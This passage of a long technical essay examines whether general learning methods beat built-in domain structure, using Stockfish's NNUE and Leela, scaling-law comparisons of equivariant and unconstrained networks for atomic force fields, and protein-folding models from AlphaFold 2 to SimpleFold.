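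The solution came from shogi, where Yu Nasu had designed an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* explains the first version in Stockfish. The network represents the board twice, once from each king's point of view. Each representation has 41,024 inputs, nearly all zero. An input is nonzero when, for example, the player's king is on a particular square and an enemy knight is on another.

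The first layer turns each set of 41,024 inputs into 256 numbers. Calculating them in the ordinary way would take more than ten million multiplications. But each input that is switched on adds its own fixed list of 256 weights to the total, so the program can update the previous position's total. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for its old square and adds the list for the new one. If the knight captures something, the program also subtracts the list for the captured piece. Only a king move requires a larger recalculation, because the inputs depend on where the king is.

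The next three layers are much smaller, with about 17,500 parameters compared with the first layer's 10.5 million. They are small because the program has to calculate them in full for every position.

NNUE's design suits a CPU. Alpha-beta moves from one position to a neighbouring one, so each step needs little new arithmetic. Each step also depends on the one before, which makes a GPU a poor fit. NNUE uses small whole numbers instead of fractions, and modern CPUs have vector instructions that perform the same operation on many such numbers at once. Adding the network roughly halved Stockfish's speed, from 100 million to 50 million positions a second. Leela, the open-source program based on AlphaZero, evaluated about 40,000 positions a second with its much larger network.

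Stockfish's network can be crude because the search corrects many of its mistakes. For example, its inputs did not include whether a king could still castle. So NNUE's inputs are specialised for chess, and its structure is specialised for alpha-beta search on a CPU. Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with alpha-beta lacked the second kind of specialisation.

### Hand-written evaluation disappears, and chosen inputs arrive

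The developers added NNUE to Stockfish in August 2020. In their own tests, published at the time, the version with the network was about 90 Elo points stronger than the one with the hand-written evaluation. One of these tests ran for 60,000 games. Stockfish 12, the first full release with NNUE, followed in September.

A general training method had produced a small, specialised network that could only judge chess positions. But developers still relied on the old program for training data. They had Stockfish search millions of positions with its hand-written evaluation, then trained the network to predict the resulting scores. The network could end up better than the hand-written evaluation because each score reflected a search several moves ahead, and the network learned to estimate that score without searching.

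Stockfish kept both its hand-written evaluation and the neural network for the next three years. The developers hoped that the old code would suggest further inputs for the network, but this "did not materialize", according to their note in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. By then the program used the hand-written evaluation only when one side was far ahead in material, because speed mattered more than accuracy in those positions. The hand-written evaluation made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and added only about 2 Elo points, so the developers deleted it in the summer of 2023. It was about 250 points weaker than the network at evaluating positions, according to the project documentation quoted in Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*.

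This absorption went further in later versions. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first official version without the hand-written evaluation, and it gained up to 27 Elo points over its predecessor. A second, smaller network replaced the old code in its last remaining use, evaluating easily decided positions. The developers removed this network two years later because it misjudged some positions.

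But they had also begun adding chess concepts again. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, has "threat inputs" that mark which pieces are under attack, and was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17. Later the same year, Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns and gained up to 44 points more. The published figures do not show how much the new inputs contributed, because version 18 also improved the search and its use of CPU instructions, and version 19 also changed the training process.

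The threat inputs supplement the learned evaluation and leave more to training than the old features did. People chose to give the network information about which pieces are under threat, but it learns in training how much a threat matters in a given position. A large network could probably work out the threats from the positions of the pieces, but Stockfish's network has to be small enough to run quickly on a CPU, so supplying them directly may take less computation. In version 19, the developers removed some of the threat inputs from version 18 because they were redundant.

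### Stockfish learns from Leela

Stockfish's network now learns from position scores produced by Leela. The Leela team provided billions of positions for Stockfish 14 in 2021, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. By Stockfish 18, the developers were training on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela, and for Stockfish 19 they used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions.

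Stockfish's developers train its small network by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Here the other model is Leela, which learns chess from self-play by AlphaZero's general method. Leela's network is too slow for Stockfish to run on tens of millions of positions a second. But the developers need Leela's evaluation of each training position only once, and the small network can then imitate those evaluations quickly in every game.

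Much of Stockfish's chess knowledge comes from Leela, a general learner, and it would therefore be misleading to describe Stockfish's success as a victory for a specialised program over a general one. Leela's data isn't strictly necessary, since the first NNUE networks learned from Stockfish's own searches and already beat the hand-written evaluation. None of the release notes gives the strength of a current Stockfish trained without Leela's data, so it is hard to say how much stronger that data makes Stockfish. Leela's training method is general, but its finished network plays only chess, as Stockfish's does.

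### The engine championships

Before NNUE, Leela and the conventional Stockfish were close rivals. Pete reported in *Stockfish Strikes Back, Tops Lc0 In Computer Chess Championship* that Leela won one of Chess.com's Computer Chess Championships and that Stockfish took back the title by only 82.5 points to 81. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), Stockfish beat Leela by 50.5 to 49.5 in the final that ended in February 2019 and by 53.5 to 46.5 in the one that ended in July 2020.

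Stockfish has won every TCEC season since. According to Chessdom's results, it has met Leela in nine of those finals, with scores ranging from 52–48 to 58.5–41.5. The first final after Stockfish adopted NNUE ended 54.5–45.5, close to the previous result, even though the network had added about 90 points in Stockfish's own tests. New versions of Leela had also come out in the meantime, and 73 of the 100 games were draws.

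In 2026, Leela missed the TCEC final for the first time in many seasons. Stockfish beat Reckless there by 59 to 41 to win its twelfth title in a row. Reckless had first applied to enter the championship in August 2024. Leela had not fallen far behind, though. It scored 50% against Stockfish in an earlier stage of the same season, although Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, gives this little weight because the two played so few games there. Blass also notes that Leela scored better than Reckless's 41 in each of its last six finals against Stockfish. In Chess.com's championship in January 2026, Leela was sixth among the semi-finalists after 52 games, with 23 points to Stockfish's 30.

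The programs are difficult to compare fairly because they need different hardware. In the forum discussion *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* (Uski and Grant, 2026), Uski estimates that Leela needs eight graphics cards costing about €20,000 to perform as well as Stockfish does on a €500 processor. This is one enthusiast's rough figure, but it suggests that Stockfish's advantage would be much greater if organisers limited the cost of the hardware. The championships are good evidence that the best chess programs combine learning with specialised structure, but weaker evidence about which method would win with equal resources.

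### Why games may be a poor guide

Games make it unusually easy for a general method to do without human knowledge. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and an exact rule for deciding the winner, so it could play 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and know the result of each one. A program that recommends medical treatments cannot try millions of them on simulated patients and trust the results. Where data are scarce or the outcome is uncertain, human knowledge may remain useful much longer than it did in chess.

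But games also make it unusually easy to find specialised improvements. Before Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, they ran three tests of 100,000 games each, enough to measure a loss of about 2 Elo points to within roughly one point. Volunteers donate the computer time for these tests. A team that can detect effects this small can try many small changes and keep the ones that work. Few other fields have such a cheap and precise test, so developers in those fields may never learn whether a hand-chosen input is helping.

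The incentives are also unusual. Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, so most players have no practical need for another 40 Elo points. Developers keep trying to gain them because their engines compete with each other. Games also have stable rules and strict time limits that reward faster code, whereas a scientist may be happy to wait overnight for a better answer.

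Even so, specialised structure developed for one game sometimes works in another. NNUE moved from shogi to chess with few changes, and the first version in Stockfish still had an unused input for every king square, apparently left over from shogi. Chess and shogi are closely related and both suit alpha-beta search, so the move was much easier than one to an unrelated problem would be.

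## Does built-in structure still help when data and compute are plentiful?

Wu's tests did not show whether KataGo's hand-made Go inputs would still help in much longer training runs, and Sutton would expect the benefit to fade. Researchers can test a given piece of structure by training networks with and without it at many scales and comparing how quickly the errors fall. People often cite a well-known theorem to argue that every problem needs its own specialised method, which might seem to make such experiments unnecessary.

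### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem says that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well, on average, on data they have not seen. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states his own result as

E(Φ | d, X) = E(Φ | d, Y)

where d is the training data, X and Y are any two algorithms, Φ is the error on examples outside d, and E is the average over all problems.

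A small example shows why. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible labellings. A learner sees three of the labels and has to guess the fourth. Two of the 16 labellings fit those three labels, one where the fourth is 0 and one where it is 1. If all 16 are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right.

The theorem applies even to cross-validation, a common and seemingly sensible way to choose between algorithms. Researchers hold back some of the data and keep the algorithm that predicts it best. Wolpert points out that, averaged over all problems, keeping the algorithm that predicts it worst would work just as well. To beat chance, a learner needs assumptions (an inductive bias) that match the problems it will meet.

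But the theorem gives narrow systems no advantage. A specialised learner is also an algorithm, so its average performance is the same as any other's. Almost all the data in that average is noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Of all strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) have a program at least k bits shorter than the string, so at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real datasets compress far more than that.

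Real problems share this simplicity, so a single broad bias towards it can serve many of them. Goldblum and colleagues trained convolutional networks designed for photographs on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as images. The networks still generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models also assigned higher probability to simpler number sequences, even before training.

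Wolpert objects that arguments from simplicity just assume a particular distribution of problems. He also notes that showing the real distribution isn't uniform does not by itself show which algorithm to use. Both points are correct, but the first is weaker against Goldblum and colleagues, who measured real datasets. A related theorem for optimisation, the search for the best solution, also depends on an unusual set of problems. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average only if rearranging the scores among the solutions always produces another problem in the set. Practical classes of problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

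The assumptions can also come from the user instead of the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that many standard algorithms are generic procedures that take two inputs, the data and a model that supplies the bias. The user chooses a suitable model for each problem, and the algorithm can be good if it does as well as possible given that model. So the no-free-lunch theorem leaves open how much people should build in, and how much that helps as data and compute grow.

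### Lower errors and steeper curves

As researchers train a type of model with more compute, its error often follows a power law:

L = A · C^(−a)

In the formula L = A · C^(−a), L is the error, C is the compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to their results. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − a · log C, which is a straight line. Built-in structure can help by lowering A, which shifts the whole line down, or by raising a, which makes it fall more steeply. The formula ignores noise that no model can predict. Where there is a lot of noise, the lines with and without built-in structure both eventually flatten out, and the difference between them matters less.

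The power law follows from a more detailed formula for the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = P/N^α + Q/D^β

Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less data. The error is lowest when α · P/N^α = β · Q/D^β. If a team keeps this balance as its budget grows, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the exponent for compute is a = αβ/(α + β). For example, if α and β are both 0.5, a is 0.25.

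Suppose a structured model and a general one both have an exponent of 0.25, but the structured one has half the error at the same compute. To halve its error and catch up, the general model needs 2^(1/0.25) = 2^4 = 16 times as much compute, whether the budget is large or small. If the available compute doubles every year, the general model will reach the structured model's present accuracy in four years, but by then the structured model will have improved as well.

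Now suppose the structured model's error is C^(−0.20) and the general model's is 2 · C^(−0.25), where C is compute. The general model starts with twice the error but improves faster. Their errors are equal at C = 2^20, or about a million units of compute. Beyond that point the general model is better, as Sutton would predict. The crossover is very sensitive to the exponents, though. If they differed by 0.04 instead of 0.05, it would come at 2^25 units, which is 32 times as much compute.

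If the structured model has the steeper exponent, its compute advantage grows without limit as training compute, C, increases. For example, if error is C^(−0.25) for the structured model and C^(−0.20) for the general one, the general model needs 32 times as much compute to match a structured model trained with 2^20 units, and 1,024 times as much to match one trained with 2^40.

| Case | General model's error ÷ structured model's, at C = 1 | At C = 2^20 | At C = 2^40 |
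|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exponents | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| General model steeper | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Structured model steeper | 1 | 2 | 4 |

### Teaching a symmetry with examples

Symmetry is a good test case because many physical problems have symmetries that are known to be exact. A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way. When a molecule rotates, for example, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it and its energy should stay the same. An equivariant network satisfies both requirements automatically.

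The alternative to built-in structure is data augmentation, or training an ordinary network on transformed copies of its examples. AlphaGo Zero's training, for example, used rotations and reflections to turn each Go position into eight.

How well this works depends on the number of copies needed. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate this number for networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms. Reflection needs only two copies of each example, and rotation needs about 20,000, which is feasible, especially because large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms at many angles. But the energy also stays the same if the atoms are listed in a different order, and 30 neighbouring atoms have more than 10^32 possible orders. Almost all modern networks for this task therefore have that symmetry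 built in. So the "unconstrained" networks in these experiments still have a good deal of built-in structure, and mainly lack rotation symmetry.

Built-in symmetry can also be inexact in practice. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of image classifiers. Convolutional networks are supposed to respond consistently when an image shifts, a form of equivariance, but common operations inside them, such as reducing the resolution, partly break this. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant whatever their architecture. After training, some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks, despite having no such symmetry built in.

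### A steady lead in rigid-body prediction

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer, the general-purpose architecture behind most language models, with an equivariant one. Each network took the positions of three to ten simulated objects at two moments as they fell and collided, and predicted their positions at the next. The laws of motion are the same wherever the scene is and whichever way it faces, as long as the direction of gravity turns with it.

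The researchers trained both types with budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs and tried several model sizes at each budget. The equivariant transformer had about half the error throughout. The fitted laws were 1.03 · C^(−0.268) for the ordinary transformer and 0.14 · C^(−0.236) for the equivariant one. The 95% confidence intervals for the exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, overlap almost completely, so the results are consistent with equal exponents and a constant proportional lead. They can't establish whether the ordinary transformer would ever catch up. If the fitted values were exact, it would do so at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, far more than anyone had used to train a model at the time.

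At the ordinary transformer's exponent, halving the error takes about 13 times as much compute. However, Brehmer and colleagues warn that two models with the same counted FLOPs could differ as much as tenfold in training time. Their equivariant network used many small operations that left the GPU idle at times, and today's chips and software suit ordinary transformers better. A tenfold difference would cancel most of the thirteenfold saving. Brehmer and colleagues still prefer to count FLOPs because better software could remove much of the delay.

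They also varied the amount of training data while holding compute at 10^18 FLOPs. With little data, the equivariant network's lead was much larger. Data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer went through the data thousands of times, because it was trained on the scenes from new angles on each pass. When there was enough data to train without repeats, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still did better for the same compute.

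### A widening lead in force fields

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a stronger conclusion. A neural force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, replacing much slower calculations from quantum mechanics. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four types on 34 million examples from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a large public dataset. All four are message-passing networks, which repeatedly update a description of each atom using information from its neighbours.

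The table gives the exponents that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted. The last column follows from them by the formula 2^(1/a).

| Network | How it represents geometry | Exponent a | Extra compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions, with no rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
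| eSEN | Finer directional patterns that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

These differences are far larger than the confidence intervals. The slopes also improved in the same way when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours on identical GPUs, so the improvement holds even though equivariant software is slow. They conclude that symmetry matters even more at larger scales and that, "contrary to common belief", developers should not leave models to learn it.

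Augmentation did not produce the steeper curve. In one test, the unconstrained network made 100 passes over 1% of the data. Without rotated copies, it began to memorise the examples and stopped following the power law. Adding them restored the exponent to about 0.14, as if the data were fresh, but eSEN's lead kept growing. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried penalising predictions that failed to rotate correctly. This required five transformed copies of every example, which increased training compute sixfold, and the exponent for compute stayed the same.

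This conflicts with Brehmer and colleagues' finding of similar exponents. If both results hold in general, the difference must come from the tasks or the networks.

### Larger general networks catch up

More recent work on atoms has mostly favoured general networks. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a standard transformer only the atoms' types and coordinates, plus global properties such as electric charge. It had no list of neighbouring atoms and no built-in symmetry. Its error followed a power law, and the team successfully predicted the performance of a 306-million-parameter model from smaller ones. With the same training compute and data, a billion-parameter version was competitive with eSEN in accuracy on energies and forces.

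This is hard to reconcile with the largest gap that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found. If their fitted laws continued to 10^20 FLOPs, the unconstrained network would have about 27 times eSEN's error. However, they left out standard transformers because training became unstable as the models grew. Their exponent of 0.142 may therefore describe one weak general network rather than general networks as a group.

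Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether built-in hints lose their value in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*. Their network, AllScAIP, also lacks built-in rotation symmetry, but it can receive two optional encodings, one for the directions between atoms and one for the distances. The table shows the average error in total energy, in thousandths of an electronvolt, with and without both encodings.

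| Parameters | Training examples | With encodings | Without encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | 85.2 | 102.9 |
| 85 million | 4 million | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| 35 million | 102 million | 48.6 | 57.9 |
| 85 million | 102 million | 37.3 | 36.1 |

The encodings helped until both the model and the dataset were large. They then made the energy predictions slightly worse but still improved the force predictions by about 2%. The larger model also ran more than three times as fast without them, so a developer with enough data would have good reason to leave them out. This is close to Sutton's account of how built-in knowledge becomes less useful over time. But it only partly tests his claim, because the network can ignore the encodings, whereas exact equivariance restricts what it can compute.

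AllScAIP learned rotational symmetry almost perfectly without having it built in. Qu and colleagues compared the forces it predicted for rotated molecules with its predictions for the unrotated molecules, turned by the same rotation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in direction, the trained network scored 0.9999, up from 0.68 before training.

After training on the full dataset, the medium-sized AllScAIP had a lower energy error than the medium-sized eSEN, about 35 compared with 49, but a higher force error, 5.2 compared with 4.8. The energy result is also weak evidence about symmetry, because the models differ in how atoms exchange information. AllScAIP lets every atom exchange information with every other, which is especially useful in large molecules, while eSEN passes information only between nearby atoms. When Qu and colleagues removed the all-to-all exchange, AllScAIP's force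 error rose from 5.2 to 6.2. This general mechanism stayed useful at every scale they tested.

Bigi and colleagues found much the same with PET, another network without built-in rotation symmetry. On a test of finding stable crystals, PET scored 0.924 to eSEN's 0.925. On a set of molecular tests, it had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. PET made three times as many passes through the molecular training data as eSEN, but each pass took less compute, and Bigi and colleagues think the total was about the same.

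Learned symmetry is only approximate, and occasionally this matters. Titanium can form an unstable crystal in which the forces on every atom cancel exactly. An equivariant model leaves the atoms in place, but PET's small errors displace them, and the simulated crystal collapses into a more stable form. Averaging PET's predictions over many rotations only delays the collapse, but users can prevent it by removing the forces that violate the crystal's symmetry.

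### When exact symmetry gets in the way

Even when a symmetry is real, the methods that enforce it can limit a network. Equivariant networks often describe an atom's surroundings with patterns of different angular orders. Order 0 is the same in all directions, order 1 points in a single direction, and higher orders add finer directional detail. In the simplest implementation, the computation needed to combine these patterns grows with the sixth power of the highest order, so doubling that order multiplies the computation by 64. Faster methods exist, but developers still usually stop at order 4 or below.

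Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) show in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that this cut-off can stop a network from generalising. They trained networks on a single arrangement of 64 gold atoms and tested them on 99 others. The task included patterns up to order 6. An equivariant network with a lower cut-off could fit some of the higher-order patterns in training by combining simpler ones, but its predictions for those patterns on new arrangements were often no better than guessing zero. It generalised only when its features went up to the full order. PET generalised without any such limit, and the compute needed to run it does not depend on the order.

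This may also explain part of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's result. When they raised the highest order in eSEN from 2 to 4, its exponent improved, although both versions respected rotation exactly. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all take account of rotation, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, so symmetry alone cannot explain the differences. The networks also differ in how much geometric detail they can represent. A general network might get the same benefit another way, such as by letting all the atoms exchange information.

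Theory also predicts a larger exponent for networks with built-in symmetry. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) treats learning as approximating a smooth function, which is easier when the function has fewer independent inputs. Ignoring a molecule's position and orientation removes six inputs. For a molecule of three atoms, this reduces the inputs from nine to three, which triples the exponent under the paper's formula. For 50 atoms, it reduces them only from 150 to 144, and the exponent rises by about 4%. Yet eSEN's exponent was nearly three times that of the unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that symmetry may do more than reduce the number of dimensions. The simpler explanation is that the networks differed in other important ways.

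Changes that add no domain knowledge can also make the curve steeper. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that doubling the number of passes through a network's core layers partway through training improved its scaling exponent. So when a structured network has a steeper curve than a general one, better general design could be the cause, or could later close the gap.

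### What would reconcile the results

The most plausible way to reconcile these findings is that built-in symmetry usually lowers the error by a roughly constant factor, while the exponent depends mainly on what else the network can represent. This would explain why Brehmer and colleagues found similar exponents for two transformers that were as alike as possible, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found very different exponents for designs that differed in many ways. Nobody has tested this explanation properly, and *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the choice between building in symmetry and learning it as "an ongoing debate".

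A better test would compare one strong architecture with and without the symmetry, tune each version separately, and measure both FLOPs and training hours over a wide range of budgets. The range needs to be wide because small differences in exponent can move the crossover a long way. Brehmer and colleagues covered a factor of 1,000 in compute, which was too little to distinguish exponents of 0.236 and 0.268. Researchers would also need to repeat the test on several tasks, since results may differ between falling objects and molecules.

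For now, the case for building in symmetry is strongest where data are scarce. Even there, a general network can sometimes compensate by training first on a related problem. Abbott and colleagues first trained PET on a large set of calculations of electron density, the distribution of electrons in a molecule, using a method that needs fairly little compute. They then adapted it to a much more accurate and computationally demanding method with fewer than a hundred new calculations. However, learned symmetry worked least well for electron density, because errors in the finer patterns shrank slowly as the model grew.

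## Have general-purpose models replaced specialised ones in science and data analysis?

General-purpose models have mostly not replaced specialised ones. Learned models have displaced much hand-built scientific software, but each usually does only one kind of work, as AlphaZero's chess network did. Protein folding is the best case to study, because since 2020 developers have tried to do without the leading program's specialised parts, one after another.

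A protein is a chain of small units called residues that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Working out one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2021 biologists had done this for about 100,000 proteins, but they knew the residue sequences of billions.

### What AlphaFold 2 built in

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a DeepMind program whose predictions came close to laboratory accuracy. In CASP14, a blind test held in 2020, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

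AlphaFold 2 learned its weights from data, but its designers built in a lot of biology and geometry. Before making a prediction, the program searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. This helps because positions that change together during evolution are often in contact in the folded protein. The network also keeps a pair representation, a table with a list of numbers for every pair of residues, and refines it over 48 blocks of layers.

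Two operations, called triangle updates, refine this table by looking at three residues at a time. The simpler one is triangle multiplication, which in outline computes

u(i,j) = g(i,j) · Σ a(i,k) · b(j,k), summed over every residue k

where u(i,j) is the update for the pair i and j, a(i,k) and b(j,k) come from the table's entries for the other two sides of the triangle, and g(i,j) is a learned gate that controls how much of the result gets through. The reasoning behind it is that distances in real space obey the triangle inequality. If residues i and j are both close to k, they can't be far from each other. Nothing in the formula enforces the inequality, however. The operation only brings the relevant entries together so that the network can learn to make them consistent. Triangle attention does a similar job but learns how much weight to give each k. Jumper and colleagues found that networks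 with either operation were highly accurate, and that using both was better still.

The last part of the network turns the table into a shape. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. Rotating all the pieces together rotates its output in exactly the same way, as in the equivariant networks for atomic forces.

### What AlphaFold 3 dropped

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) removed much of AlphaFold 2's specialised structure. AlphaFold 3 has no rigid pieces, side-chain angles or built-in treatment of rotation. Instead, it uses diffusion, a general technique also common in image generation. It starts from random atomic coordinates and removes the noise step by step. The team had noticed that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's final module had only a modest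 effect on accuracy. They also cut the processing of alignments to four small blocks.

They had a practical reason, since the rigid pieces and angles were specific to amino acids, and AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, RNA, ions and drug-like molecules. The program became both more general and more accurate. On 428 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, it greatly outperformed Vina, a conventional docking program, even though Vina used information from the solved structure that nobody would have in practice. AlphaFold 3 did not match the best RNA predictions from the following CASP contest, which were made with help from human experts.

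But the pair table and its 48 blocks of triangle updates stayed largely unchanged. According to *SeedFold* (2025), a study of how to scale up folding models, the pair table largely determines the structure, and the final module mostly translates it into coordinates, an easier task. This may be why a general technique could replace the final module first. Evolutionary information also still mattered. Like its predecessor, AlphaFold 3 was less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

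### Folding with a standard transformer

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) went further with Apple's SimpleFold, which they built from standard transformer blocks, without alignments, a pair table, triangle updates or equivariant layers. They trained it on randomly rotated protein structures so that it would learn rotational symmetry from the data. The largest version has 3 billion parameters.

The table shows average TM-scores, which measure how closely a predicted shape matches the real one overall, where 1 is a perfect match. CAMEO22 has 183 test proteins, and the harder CASP14 set has 70.

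| Model | Source of evolutionary information | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignments | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Alignments | 0.864 | 0.802 |
| AlphaFlow | Alignments | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| ESMFold | Protein language model | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| ESMFlow | Protein language model | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Protein language model | 0.837 | 0.720 |
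| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Protein language model | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on CAMEO22 but only 85% on CASP14. Some of the shortfall may be due to SimpleFold generating samples from a range of possible shapes, rather than to its plain architecture, because these tests usually accept only one right answer. Retraining AlphaFold 2 to generate samples, which produced AlphaFlow, lowered its CASP14 score by about 0.1. ESMFlow is a closer comparison because it also generates samples and uses the same family of protein language models as SimpleFold, and SimpleFold scores higher than ESMFlow on both sets. Sampling is also useful for proteins that change shape when another molecule binds to them, and SimpleFold scored higher than AlphaFlow on these.

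Larger versions did better, as Sutton would expect, but the last gains were small. Going from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, with about four times as many training structures, raised the score by only 0.002 on CAMEO22 and 0.008 on CASP14. It is far from clear that further increases in model size and data would close the gap with AlphaFold 2.

SimpleFold also relies heavily on more specialised systems. It takes its description of each sequence from ESM2-3B, a protein language model with another 3 billion parameters, whose weights Wang and colleagues left fixed. ESM2-3B was trained on a huge number of protein sequences, so it probably supplies much of the information that an alignment would. Only about 160,000 of SimpleFold's training structures came from experiments, while nearly nine million were predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, both of which use triangle updates. The reverse happened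 in chess, where Stockfish's specialised network learned from Leela.

AlphaFold 2 was also trained on predicted structures, but they were its own. Jumper and colleagues ran a trained version on about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions and trained the network again from scratch on these and the experimental structures. They report that the network could already reach high accuracy from experimental structures alone. Wang and colleagues found that the final accuracy of a mid-sized SimpleFold tended to rise as they added predicted structures to its training data. So SimpleFold shows that a folding model can run without triangle updates, but not that researchers could have trained one without AlphaFold 2.

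### Triangle updates are still in use

Most leading folding models have kept the triangle updates, and this specialised design also gets better with scale. Some developers are enlarging the pair representation, the table that the updates work on. *SeedFold* reports that widening it from 128 numbers per pair to 512 was the most effective way to improve a folding model. *Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, 2026) notes that other recent models have widened it to 256 or 384.

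The drawback is the amount of calculation. A protein with L residues has L² pairs, and updating each pair involves all L possible third residues, so the work grows with L³. Doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. At 2,048 residues, updating every pair once involves about 8.6 billion triples.

General-purpose software handles triangle attention poorly. Training a transformer usually relies on FlashAttention, a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU) that avoids storing large intermediate results. Triangle attention consists of L separate attention calculations that share one table of adjustments. Training requires adding up corrections to that table across all L calculations, which FlashAttention was not designed to do. *TurboPairFormer* (Ran, Lowman and colleagues, 2026) found that existing kernels either repeated the same calculation three times, added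 the corrections in an unpredictable order or stored an enormous table.

Ran and colleagues' own kernel does the calculation once and adds the corrections in a fixed order. It divides the work into blocks of 64 by 32 entries and uses the data-moving circuits in NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the only chips it was written for. In a test on 16 of these GPUs, it completed each training step 1.73 times as fast as the default kernel in OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, and 1.13 times as fast as NVIDIA's kernel. The test covered eight implementations, a sign of how much effort developers are putting into a single operation. NVIDIA's *About BioNeMo Inference Runtime* describes another library for running such models, which the company justifies by saying that general-purpose software does not fully optimise their specialised operations. NVIDIA has an interest in saying this because it sells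 the chips, but Ran and colleagues' measurements also support the claim.

Other researchers are trying to remove part of the structure. *Triangle Multiplication is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) describes Pairmixer, which drops triangle attention, keeps triangle multiplication and matches the standard design at several model sizes. Moradzadeh and colleagues replaced triangle operations with TriHyena, which needs less computation and is adapted from a method for long sequences. It passes information along the chain according to how far apart two residues are in the sequence, without using the third side of the triangle. Its computation grows only slightly faster than the square of the sequence length.

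They tested it by training three small versions of RoseTTAFold-3, whose blocks each contain two triangle multiplications and two triangle attentions. The scores below measure how closely the predicted distances between nearby atoms match the real ones.

| Operations in each block | Single proteins | Where two proteins meet | Where a protein meets a small molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 multiplications, 2 attentions | 0.641 | 0.290 | 0.425 |
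| 2 multiplications, 2 TriHyena | 0.644 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| 4 TriHyena | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.386 |

TriHyena replaced triangle attention without losing accuracy, and it trained 2.8 times as fast on average. Replacing triangle multiplication as well did little harm to predictions for single proteins but clearly worsened predictions of how molecules fit together. This may be because residues in different molecules don't share a chain along which distance can be meaningfully measured. Moradzadeh and colleagues also mention a simpler possible explanation, that they trained on pieces of at most 256 units but tested on structures of up to 1,100.

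Even the less demanding operation ended up fitted to particular chips. Its usual algorithm needs the least arithmetic, but on NVIDIA's B200 and B300 GPUs, a version that does more arithmetic can be faster for proteins of up to 2,048 residues because it uses the chips' many matrix circuits.

### "The Illusion of Replacement"

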